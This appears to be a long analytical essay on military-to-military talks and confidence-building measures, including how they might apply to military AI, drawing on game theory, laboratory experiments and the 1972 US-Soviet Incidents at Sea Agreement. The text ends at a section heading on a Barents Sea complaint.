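# Military talks on AI when trust is low: what the record of earlier arms-control channels shows

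## The claim, and what it would mean for a channel to work

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. The same day, the two countries' militaries agreed to resume high-level talks, the German broadcaster DW (2026) reported.

Military-to-military talks are held directly between serving officers or defence ministries, rather than between diplomats or private experts. Since the Cold War, rival states have used them to announce exercises, agree on how ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and ask each other to explain unexpected movements. More recently, researchers and officials have proposed such talks about artificial intelligence, which armed forces now use for intelligence work, choosing targets and advising commanders.

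The proposal has an obvious difficulty, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre acknowledge in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They concede that such talks are "most challenging precisely when they are needed the most", when each side sees little of the other and trusts it even less. But they add that history shows the talks are possible and sometimes valuable. They give no examples alongside that claim, though elsewhere in the paper they describe the Soviet-American hotline of 1963 and the naval agreement of 1972.

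### Need, possibility, usefulness

The claim has three parts: rivals need talks most when trust is low (need), they can hold talks at such times (possibility), and those talks do some good (usefulness). Any one of these could be false while the other two are true.

The argument that low trust makes talks more necessary starts from how armed forces judge one another. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, in an essay for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observe that militaries tend to assume the worst about each other's intentions and capabilities. A stray aircraft that a friendly neighbour would put down to a navigation error can then look like a probe. The UN Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament similarly argues in *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) that measures to reduce ambiguity matter more as tensions rise, while the conditions that sustain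 them come under strain. Still, the danger may depend less on trust than on how often forces meet. Wary partners who share a crowded strait have more to discuss than hostile states whose ships never come near each other. Satellites and spies may also give each side most of the information it would get from talks, and the CNAS paper acknowledges that AI could make military power easier to see. Under those conditions, talks might be easy to arrange and mildly helpful, but low trust would not be what made them matter.

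Talks are not possible when one side will not answer the phone. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, has not answered calls from British counterparts since 2022, according to InoSMI's *Россия игнорирует британских военных. Напряжение в Лондоне растет* (2026), a Russian translation of a report in The Times. Moscow sends only polite notes. Britain and Russia may still need contact, and a conversation could still be worthwhile.

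Talks can also go ahead and achieve nothing. Delegations may read out prepared statements or offer only cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Talks can even do harm. In a policy brief on AI safety among great powers, Imbrie and Kania point out that working with a rival on safer military AI may also make the rival's systems more reliable, so that it fields them sooner. In 1961 Donald Brennan, an early arms-control theorist, proposed the sensible standard that measures should remove more danger than they introduce (reprinted by Michael Krepon in *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Results often fall between success and failure. On the disputed border between India and China, agreements meant to prevent escalation did not stop the clashes of 2020. Yet soldiers on both sides generally kept to the rule against firearms, and according to the CNAS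 paper, such norms probably lowered the death toll.

### The basic terms

A channel is a standing, agreed way for two governments or militaries to meet or exchange messages, such as a hotline that duty officers can ring at any hour, a yearly meeting or a notification centre. A general's one-off visit to a rival capital may include talks, but it does not by itself create a channel.

Channels belong to a larger family, confidence-building measures: agreed steps that make military activity easier to read without limiting the size of forces. Ioana Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the standard UN definition, "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build mutual trust. The scholar Marie-France Desjardins sorts them into four kinds:

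- sharing information and communicating;
- admitting inspectors and observers;
- "rules of the road" for military operations;
- limits on the readiness and operations of forces.

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states meeting in Helsinki agreed to voluntary notices and observation visits for major military activities. The practical measures that the UN Disarmament Commission recommended in 2017 also include direct channels of communication, according to *Military confidence building measures*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Puscas acknowledges that such measures have not always succeeded.

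In the narrow sense, arms control means limits on the numbers or types of weapons, such as those in New START. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration* that the treaty's end left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. In the wide sense, arms control means any restraint on weapons or their use that possible enemies agree to. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic account of this wide sense in 1961, writing that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides also want to avoid a war that neither intends, to hold down the costs and risks of competing, and to limit the violence if war comes. A year earlier, Schelling (1960) had argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms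 stablization* that a state could work with its enemies to make nuclear forces "less accident-prone" without disarming or giving up its own military policy.

Narrow arms control can stall while other contacts continue. In October 2026, eight months after the Russian and US militaries agreed to talk again, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the two countries had no arms-control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the margins of events (RIA Novosti, *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков*, 2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan classes the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 as confidence-building because it does not restrain either country's AI and has no means of enforcement.

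Transparency is how much each side can see of the other's forces, activities and intentions. Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement. An honest letter announcing an exercise of 20,000 troops adds to transparency. An inspector who travels to the exercise and counts the troops provides verification. European states took eleven years to move from voluntary notices to the verifiable measures of the 1986 Stockholm Document.

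Trust is one side's belief that the other will not exploit its restraint or openness. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2005) similarly defined it as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own. Nicholas Wheeler (2008), drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that purely self-interested actors would always exploit others when it was profitable, so trust must include a willingness to forgo gains. Kydd also holds that cooperation between states requires some trust. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* contrasts this with the Israeli politician Ehud Barak's view that leaders can reach agreement without trust by respecting each other's interests.

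Military channels mostly follow Barak's logic. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow each accepted that war might come. According to the CNAS paper, both wanted to make sure that any war would result from a decision, not an accident or a misunderstanding. A government can want that even if it believes the worst of its rival. The United Nations board makes a related distinction between measures that build trust, which often need long political effort, and measures that build confidence, which can work where trust is low.

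A lack of common interests may therefore be a worse obstacle than a lack of trust. Horowitz and Scharre cite cyberspace, where the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in how states should behave, and attempts at common rules have produced little. It is unclear whether military AI will be more like nuclear accidents or cyber operations.

### Why military AI raises the question

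AI is a general-purpose technology, and many of its military uses, such as office work, carry no special danger of war. The concern is with systems that watch for attacks, advise commanders in a crisis or act on their own near a rival's forces. Such systems can fail in unfamiliar ways. They learn from examples, and for some tasks, such as detecting a nuclear attack, hardly any real examples exist. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre described systems that did well in the laboratory but failed badly when conditions changed in ways that would not have troubled a person. AI has improved enormously since then, but unevenly. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI that falls short of superintelligence might still overlook things that people grasp by intuition, and adversaries can manipulate it. Commanders who forget this may rely on it too heavily.

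Speed is a problem even when the software works. If one side can act in seconds, the other comes under pressure to automate too, even if its commanders would rather not, and there is less time to check a report or call the rival. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers escalation likely to outpace diplomacy in the longer run. It also warns that AI-generated disinformation could corrupt the information that crisis channels depend on. Better tools for early warning and communication could partly offset these effects, or even reverse them, if governments deploy them in time.

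Rivals also have trouble assessing such systems from outside. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what a software update changed in a drone. If an autonomous vehicle fires on a patrol, the patrol's government cannot tell whether leaders ordered the shot, the programming produced it in a situation nobody foresaw, or something broke. Governments have never fully controlled their soldiers, so this ambiguity is old, but with an autonomous system it is possible that no human intended the act at all. The result can be inadvertent escalation, in which a confrontation grows more violent although neither side meant it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could interact to cause this without any machine deciding to start a war.

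### A false warning

A false alarm in 1983 shows how these problems combine. On September 26, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that an American nuclear strike was on its way. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the computer had made an error and did not report the warning up the chain of command.

Suppose an officer in the same position works with an AI system that combines satellite and radar data and has made no mistake in three years. One night it reports five incoming missiles with high confidence. In fact, the rival has launched a research rocket from an unusual site, on a path unlike anything in the training data. The officer has only a few minutes and would have to reject a warning from a system with a perfect record. The officer defers to the machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias, and passes the warning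 on. Bomber crews run to their aircraft. The rival sees the bombers, knows of no reason for them and raises its own alert, which the AI system then counts as further evidence of an attack.

A telephone call during a crisis might help, but what the two sides did beforehand counts for at least as much. A government that had launched an attack would deny it, so a denial is weak evidence. A launch notice from two days before is more useful, because the officer can compare the warning with it. An attacker could file a false notice, but doing so would draw attention to the time and place of the launch. That makes an honest notice something of a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would be less willing to take than a peaceful one. It would also help if each side had explained before the crisis how many people must confirm an AI warning before forces move, although few militaries would want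 to tell a rival that.

AI might also prevent the false alarm in the first place. *Out of the Loop Again* includes the argument that software able to process huge amounts of data quickly could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

### Four tests

Preventing such a night is risk reduction, which means making war by accident, misreading or loss of control less likely, whether or not relations improve. Four questions that the historical record can answer are enough to judge whether a channel helps reduce risk in this way.

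1. Did the two sides agree on the channel amid hostility?
2. Did it stay in use in later crises?
3. Did it carry information not otherwise available?
4. Did it go with fewer dangerous incidents?

Two of the four tests, whether states agreed to a channel while hostile and whether they used it in later crises, help show whether such a channel is possible. The other two, whether it gave them new information and whether incidents fell, help show whether it is useful. None of the four shows how much a channel is needed, because that depends on how dangerous the situation would be without one.

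In an invented case, two hostile neighbours set up a telephone line between their air-defence headquarters a month after a collision kills a pilot, so they have plainly reached an agreement amid hostility. Over the next two years, officers ring each other forty times. Thirty-six of the calls announce flights that the other side's radar would have picked up anyway. In the other four, one side admits that it has lost control of a drone, which no radar could have shown. The line passes the test of sharing information, though only because of those four calls. Then a border crisis breaks out, and the line fails when it would have mattered most, because one government orders its officers not to answer and the line goes unused for nine days.

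Meanwhile dangerous passes between aircraft have fallen from twenty a year to eight. One of the air forces has also moved its patrols back from the border to save fuel, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the telephone. The test is therefore only whether incidents fell while the channel operated, which is a weaker standard than whether the channel reduced them. Quiet years are also hard to interpret. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that a lack of escalation does not show that the pressure was low, since people may have been managing a high risk, sometimes barely.

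### The evidence and its weak points

Several kinds of evidence bear on these tests. Formal models and laboratory games can isolate the effect of trust, but the modeller chooses the assumptions and the players risk only small sums. The records of particular channels, including naval agreements, emergency lines, launch notices and inspections, show what officers did under real pressure. However, we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without those channels, and much of the testimony comes from people who ran them. The Chinese-American record is closer to the present rivalry over AI, but when a call goes unanswered, it is hard to tell whether the channel was badly designed or unwanted. Comparisons across many agreements don't depend on a single case, but states tend to sign what they already meant to do. Talks on military AI are the most direct evidence, but they are so recent that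 hardly any crisis has tested them.

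## What models and laboratory games predict

### Gray's paradox

The British-born strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control between enemies must fail because they are enemies. Gray (1992), in *House of Cards*, drew his evidence from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the Soviet-American negotiations that began in 1969. The argument has four premises:

1. Political conflict drives states to arm. Their weapons are a symptom of hostility more than a cause of it.
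2. Only hostile states need arms control.
3. The more motivated two states are to fight each other, the less willing they are to accept serious limits on their weapons.
4. Once relations turn friendly, limits are easy to agree on and no longer matter much.

Gray concluded that arms control is therefore "either impossible or unimportant", which he called the arms control paradox. The record partly supports him. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, who concluded that relations between Washington and Moscow affected arms control far more than the reverse.

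David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies the paradox to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He observes that the United States needs no arms treaties with Britain or France. It might want them with Russia and China, but he expects no useful agreement because those governments hope to overturn the world order that Washington is trying to keep stable. He still accepts regular discussions, and he points out that when Congress restricted military dealings with Russia after 2014, it did not forbid the two militaries to communicate. But he thinks military-to-military talks will probably disappoint as long as the two sides' aims conflict, and that more dialogue may reveal more disagreements. He also warns that Washington tends to delay weapons programmes while it negotiates over them. That is a reasonable worry about treaties, but it hardly applies to a telephone line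 or a launch notice, since neither requires anyone to delay a weapons programme.

Schelling and Halperin argued in 1961 that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls this the "fundamental postulate" of arms control. The claim was surprising at the time because it placed the common interest in military policy, where most people expected the conflict to be deepest. It rests on what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If striking first brings a large advantage and a government thinks war is likely, it may attack even though it would prefer peace, because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Two governments that detest each other would both gain from removing that pressure. Jervis notes that even in the Second World War, the two sides refrained from using poison gas.

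Gray's third premise is therefore too broad. Hostility makes a state reluctant to give up strength, but it need not make the state indifferent to accidents. Jervis concedes to the pessimists that fear of surprise attack is only one cause of war, and that a determined aggressor has to be deterred as well as reassured. He also credits the arms-control successes of the Gorbachev years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union. Gray's paradox fits the history of treaties fairly well, but it is a poorer guide to channels that leave arsenals unchanged.

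### An arming game

A simple game shows how two governments can end up arming even though both would rather not. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon. The numbers show how much a government values each outcome.

| | The rival holds back | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **The government holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The government arms** | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best. But suppose one of them thinks the rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, while arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each government thinks the other is 60 percent likely to hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so both will arm and get 2 each instead of 4.

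A promise of restraint may not be credible, because a government that intends to arm also gains if its rival believes the promise. It gets 3 if the rival holds back and only 2 if the rival arms. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990. As Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) explain it in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, the rival learns only what the government wants it to do, which it already knew.

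### How a costly signal changes the odds

Now suppose that some governments are hostile. They value a one-sided advantage at 5 instead of 3, so they arm no matter what they expect the rival to do. A peaceful government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is hostile, and it assumes that a peaceful rival would hold back. Restraint then has an expected value of 2 and arming has an expected value of 2.5, so the peaceful government arms.

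Before the decision, however, the rival can withdraw its bombers from bases near the border. That would spoil a planned attack, so hostile governments are less willing to do it: 90 percent of peaceful governments would take the step, but only 30 percent of hostile ones. If the bombers leave, the probability that the rival is peaceful becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

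Restraint is now worth 3 and arming 2.75, so the peaceful government holds back. It still takes a risk, since one in four rivals that send this signal is hostile. If the bombers stay, the probability that the rival is peaceful falls to 12.5 percent. A bare promise leaves it at 50 percent, because every government would make one.

The same withdrawal may not be enough when initial trust is lower. A government that starts out 25 percent confident ends up at 50 percent, short of the two-thirds it needs. With these numbers, the withdrawal works only if initial trust is above 40 percent.

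In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd (2000) found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the two-round version of the model. Both players choose whether to cooperate over something minor, see what the other did, and then choose again over something more important. If the first stake is too small, a hostile player cooperates so that it can betray its partner later for a larger prize. If it is too large, a peaceful player does not dare to cooperate. There is always a range in between where only peaceful players cooperate, because being betrayed hurts both types equally but only the hostile type gives up a prize by cooperating. The less the players trust each other, the smaller the first stake needs to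 be. Kydd's historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who pursued a strategy of reassurance at the end of the Cold War.

An easy first step in a military channel may therefore prove very little, since a hostile state might willingly give notice of its exercises for years. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a related problem in which a state that strictly returns both cooperation and defection gives hostile partners a strong reason to cooperate, which makes their cooperation weaker evidence of their intentions. Strict reciprocity makes trust harder to build in this way, but it could still reduce risk, because a hostile state's notices help prevent misreadings even if they reveal nothing about its motives.

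### When talk alone can prevent an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that, under demanding conditions, cheap talk can play a role between governments that each benefit from the other's restraint, even though Aumann's objection seems to rule this out.

In their model, each government knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. The cost can be political or psychological as well as financial. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that facing an armed rival without the new weapon means a loss of 12, and that being the only one to have it brings a gain of 1. One government in ten has a cost below 1 and arms whatever its rival does. A government with a cost of 2 would rather that neither side armed. But there is a one-in-ten chance that its rival will arm, in which case arming avoids the loss of 12, and a nine-in-ten chance that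 its rival won't, in which case arming brings the gain of 1. Arming is therefore worth 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, which is more than its cost, so the government arms. Every government with a cost below 2.1 does the same, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 21 percent. At that level of risk, governments with costs up to 3.3 arm too, then those with costs up to 4.6, and after a few more rounds all of them arm.

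Making aggressive governments rarer slows this spiral but does not stop it. If F(c) is the share of governments whose cost of arming is c or less, and d is the loss from facing an armed rival unarmed, then every government arms whenever F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) connect this result to Thomas Hobbes's argument that a few people who enjoy conquest can make everyone else aggressive in self-defence.

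Next, let each government announce "hawk" or "dove" before it decides. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no government gains by departing, that works as follows:

- The most aggressive governments say "dove" and then arm.
- Fairly tough governments say "hawk". They hold back if the rival also says "hawk", and otherwise arm.
- All the others say "dove". They hold back if the rival also says "dove", and otherwise arm.

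Fairly tough governments say "hawk" because they care most about matching the rival's choice, and saying it removes all doubt about what the rival will do. It also identifies them, which stops fear from spreading from the most aggressive governments through the fairly tough ones to everyone else. The remaining governments can then risk believing a rival that says "dove", although some that say it are lying.

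How well talk works depends on how rare the aggressive governments are. If the other numbers above stay the same but the gain from being the only one armed is reduced until only one government in a thousand always arms, everyone still arms without talk. With talk, both sides hold back about 85 percent of the time. That figure falls to about 63 percent if one government in a hundred always arms. At one in ten, this equilibrium no longer exists.

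The result has other limits. Even when talk could work, there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government may want to attack even a rival it expects to stay peaceful, and talk does not help. Most importantly for military channels, the result concerns doubt about motives. Baliga and Sjöström state that cheap talk cannot solve the problem of an imperfect warning system. Such a system produced the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

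Baliga and Sjöström describe Britain in 1912 as a sincere dove, because it sought a halt in battleship building with Germany and meant it. Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British. They call Ronald Reagan a hawk who nevertheless concluded successful arms-control talks. Leaders are much easier to sort into these types decades later than they were at the time. In their later article, Baliga and Sjöström argue that a third party can use cheap talk to provoke a conflict between two others, so even rivals with a good channel may have to contend with messages from people who want it to fail.

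### Seeing enough without exposing too much

In the models described so far, neither government could do much to change what the other saw. In practice, a state that wants its rival to believe it has not armed can let inspectors in. With enough monitoring, the rival would not need to trust it at all. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom allow such monitoring.

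They argue that inspectors learn more than they were sent to check. Someone checking a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Under any deal, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose a government would cheat on a ban unless its rival had at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. The rival's spies and satellites give it only a 40 percent chance. Inspections could make up the difference, but once they push the chance above 50 percent, they expose so many of the government's weaknesses that the rival would be tempted to attack. No level of inspection can then deter cheating without tempting the rival to attack. If a more careful inspection procedure raised the safe limit to 70 percent, any chance of detection between 60 and 70 percent would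 meet both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman's model has three possible outcomes. If spies and satellites are enough to detect cheating, states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. If they need inspections and can allow them with reasonable safety, they can make an "open" deal. Otherwise they make no deal. The model also implies that states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections exposed nothing else of military value.

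Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. In Iraq between 1990 and 2003, foreign intelligence agencies could not confirm on their own that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. Most of the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have opened up and the war would not have happened. The evidence for Saddam's fear is strong because it includes recordings of meetings with senior officials. The claim about the war is more speculative because it assumes that Washington would have settled for proof of disarmament.

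Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of what they made. The British government resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. An inspection would have shown the French how little Britain's promise to protect them was worth.

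During the Cold War, a proposed freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because those missiles were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor at one production site that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

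These cases qualify Gray's paradox. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the superpowers could agree in 1972 on what they had failed to agree on in 1964 largely because they could see more. Gray could reply that politics had also improved, and a single pair of negotiations can't separate the two explanations. Coe and Vaynman also knew how each negotiation had ended when they judged how dangerous inspections had seemed, which creates some risk of circular reasoning. Documents from the time reduce that risk. A 1951 CIA report, for example, warned that more thorough inspections would reduce Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. Vaynman's 2026 book on the subject covers many more agreements.

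The implications are mostly encouraging for channels that carry notices without inspections. A government that announces a rocket launch chooses what to disclose, usually little more than a time and a place. This gives away few secrets, so even bitter enemies should be able to accept it. Voluntary reports can still allow inferences that the sender did not intend. For instance, a long series of launch notices might show how fast a missile programme is moving.

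A notice about one launch gives no information about missiles hidden elsewhere, so it provides only weak assurance and cannot support a limit that requires inspections. Such notices are most useful when the receiver can check them independently, as a radar crew can with a rocket launch. Notices about AI systems would be harder to check in this way.

More openness isn't always better, either. In *Strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation*, Baliga and Sjostrom model a small country that refuses arms inspections by a larger one. Uncertainty about its weapons partly substitutes for building them, so the small country has less reason to arm, although it may still be attacked. A weak state might resist a channel designed to end all ambiguity simply to hide its weakness.

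### What people do in the laboratory

The models assume that governments calculate well. Experiments with real people show where that assumption fails.

In the early 1960s the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of players run rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. The short route included a one-lane stretch of road, so the players had to take turns or use a long detour that lost them 10 cents a trip. In some games only Acme had a gate that could block the short route, and in others both players had one. *Negotiation In Psychology* recounts that a player with the only gate did better than the other player. But both did worse when both had gates, even though Bolt then had a way to make threats too.

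Deutsch and Krauss then repeated the experiment and let the players talk through headphones. This made no significant difference to the players' earnings. Players under threat often left the line unused, and how much they said was unrelated to how much they earned. These results suggest that opponents may not use a hotline, or benefit from it, once it is installed. They also suggest an advantage for channels that require a message on fixed occasions, since these do not depend on someone choosing to call an opponent during a dispute.

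Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's objection directly, with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each volunteer played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In half of the sessions, players first announced what they intended to do, and the instructions said that these announcements were not binding. The experimenters used two games with nearly identical payoffs. Only one resembled the arming game, in that a player who intended to play safe gained if the other player cooperated. Without talk, people behaved much the same in both games and mostly chose the safer option.

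| | The safe player gains nothing from the other's cooperation | The safe player gains from the other's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperate, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who cooperate after announcing that they will | 87% | 45% |
| Choices do not match, without talk | 30% | 27% |
| Choices do not match, with talk | 13.5% | 47% |

The results mostly supported Aumann. Players made similar promises in both games, but in the game that resembles an arms race they broke them more often than they kept them. Talk still helped a little, but it also made mismatches far more common, and in a mismatch the player who cooperates gets the worst result. A promise that is only partly believable may therefore be more dangerous than silence, because it persuades some people to take risks that their partners then exploit. The experiment does not refute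 Baliga and Sjöström, because their result depends on players being unsure of each other's preferences, and the players in Manchester all knew the payoffs.

The main evidence on costly signals comes from Yoder and Haynes, who tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired players at random, assigned each a peaceful or hostile role, and told them the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Each pair then played the model's two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice those of the second. In the second round, two peaceful players earned a dollar each if both cooperated, but a peaceful player who cooperated alone earned nothing.

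The signals worked much as Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves came from peaceful players, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stake was neither very small nor very large. But they cooperated much less than the model predicts, and initial trust mattered more. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of having a peaceful partner, 60 to 80 percent of peaceful pairs did not end up cooperating, even at middling stakes. Kydd's claim that peaceful states can reassure each other no matter how little trust they start with therefore seems too optimistic about how people behave.

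Generalising from students playing for a dollar to armies takes some care. Yoder and Haynes treat the laboratory as a place to test whether a theory fails under favourable conditions. They gave players exactly the incentives in Kydd's model and told them the true odds of meeting a hostile partner, which no government knows. If people have trouble building trust even with that help, it would be rash to assume that defence ministries find it easy.

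Other differences between the students and naval officers could make cooperation more or less likely. The students in these games met strangers once, while officers may face the same counterparts for years and can punish a broken promise later. Officers also have intelligence staffs to check what they hear, but superiors may forbid them to talk, and a misplaced act of trust could get people killed. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of how often armed forces would keep an agreement. The direction of the effects is more likely to hold outside the laboratory, particularly the finding that promises persuade less when a liar would profit from them. None of these experiments included a false alarm or an accident, so they provide little evidence about whether a call would help in an emergency.

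## The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea

The best-known agreement between the American and Soviet navies, the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), came about because of accidents, which the laboratory games left out. In May 1972 the two governments set rules for warships and military aircraft that meet outside territorial waters. They also agreed that their admirals would meet every year to go through each other's complaints. People who argue that hostile militaries can talk usefully often cite INCSEA, sometimes with a figure for how much it reduced dangerous encounters.

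### From collisions to talks

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy, which had mostly stayed near its own coasts, began to challenge American ships on every ocean. *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), by the naval historian David Winkler for the Naval History and Heritage Command, describes how Soviet crews aimed weapons at carrier groups, fired flares, dazzled sailors with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously near ships that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. American crews behaved in much the same way. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who took part as a captain and later headed the US Navy, called it a "running game of chicken" and admitted that it took two to play. The Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, particularly objected to American jets flying low over Soviet ships.

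On May 10, 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. The next day another Soviet destroyer hit the Walker. The collisions did little more than dent the ships, but Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, suggested that captains in such situations might be allowed to fire. Gorshkov replied that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided, as Griffiths (2010) recounts in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*.

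President Johnson's administration proposed talks to the Soviet Union on April 16, 1968. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, counts a bomber crash among the events that led to the agreement. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 made several close passes by the carrier Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. But the crash came more than five weeks after the American offer, and Moscow still did not take up the offer.

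The Soviet government finally accepted the American invitation to talks on November 10, 1970. A Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier Ark Royal the evening before, but Winkler doubts that any bureaucracy reacts so quickly. He thinks the Soviets had several motives. At a reception in Leningrad, a Soviet captain told an American negotiator that the navy had grown too fast and worried about how officers in their early thirties were handling the new missile cruisers they commanded. That explanation is plausible, though it rests on one conversation that the American recalled two decades later. The Soviet Union also had a large new merchant fleet that it could not protect from harassment, and its navy stood to gain prestige from dealing with the Americans as an equal.

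Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, consider fear of escalation the most likely main reason for the agreement. A collision between two aircraft under ground control was unlikely to escalate, but one between two large fleets could draw in every ship nearby. They add that by 1970 each side was spying on the other in similar ways, so both had vulnerable ships and aircraft to protect.

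The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, then under secretary of the US Navy, returned with a provisional text that met all the main American aims. According to the White House memo *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), this was partly because the Soviets had agreed to postpone questions about encounters between aircraft, which Warner had no authority to discuss. The hardest dispute was over a Soviet demand for a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused because it would have hampered their intelligence gathering and might have set a precedent in wider negotiations on the law of the sea. After a second round in Washington, the Soviets settled for general rules of conduct. Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement on May 25, 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

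The United States was then at war with North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and that spring the White House had considered harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba. The naval talks therefore show that rivals can agree on rules while they back opposite sides in a war. They are weaker evidence that rivals can do so without any improvement in relations, because Moscow had ignored the same offer for more than two and a half years and the summit also produced nearly a dozen other agreements, including the first limits on nuclear missiles.

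### What the rules require

The agreement commits both navies to the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions, then adds rules for situations that those rules cover poorly, such as a ship spying on another or an aircraft approaching a carrier. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, and Pedrozo's article set out the main prohibitions. Crews must not:

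- simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side;
- fire flares or launch objects towards its ships and aircraft in a way that endangers them;
- shine searchlights at the bridge of a ship;
- perform aerobatics over ships;
- get in the way of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.

Spy ships may go on watching, as long as they keep far enough away to avoid a collision.

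Captains also use an agreed code to announce what they are about to do, by flag, flashing light or radio. For example, according to the Federation of American Scientists, UY2 means "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises", and ZL3 means that a signal was received but not understood. Such signals are easier to believe than promises not to arm, because a captain who signals a left turn and then turns right gains nothing and may wreck his own ship.

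The two governments normally give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to another summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships. The agreement does not cover submerged submarines or territorial waters, and it does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

### A complaint from the Barents Sea

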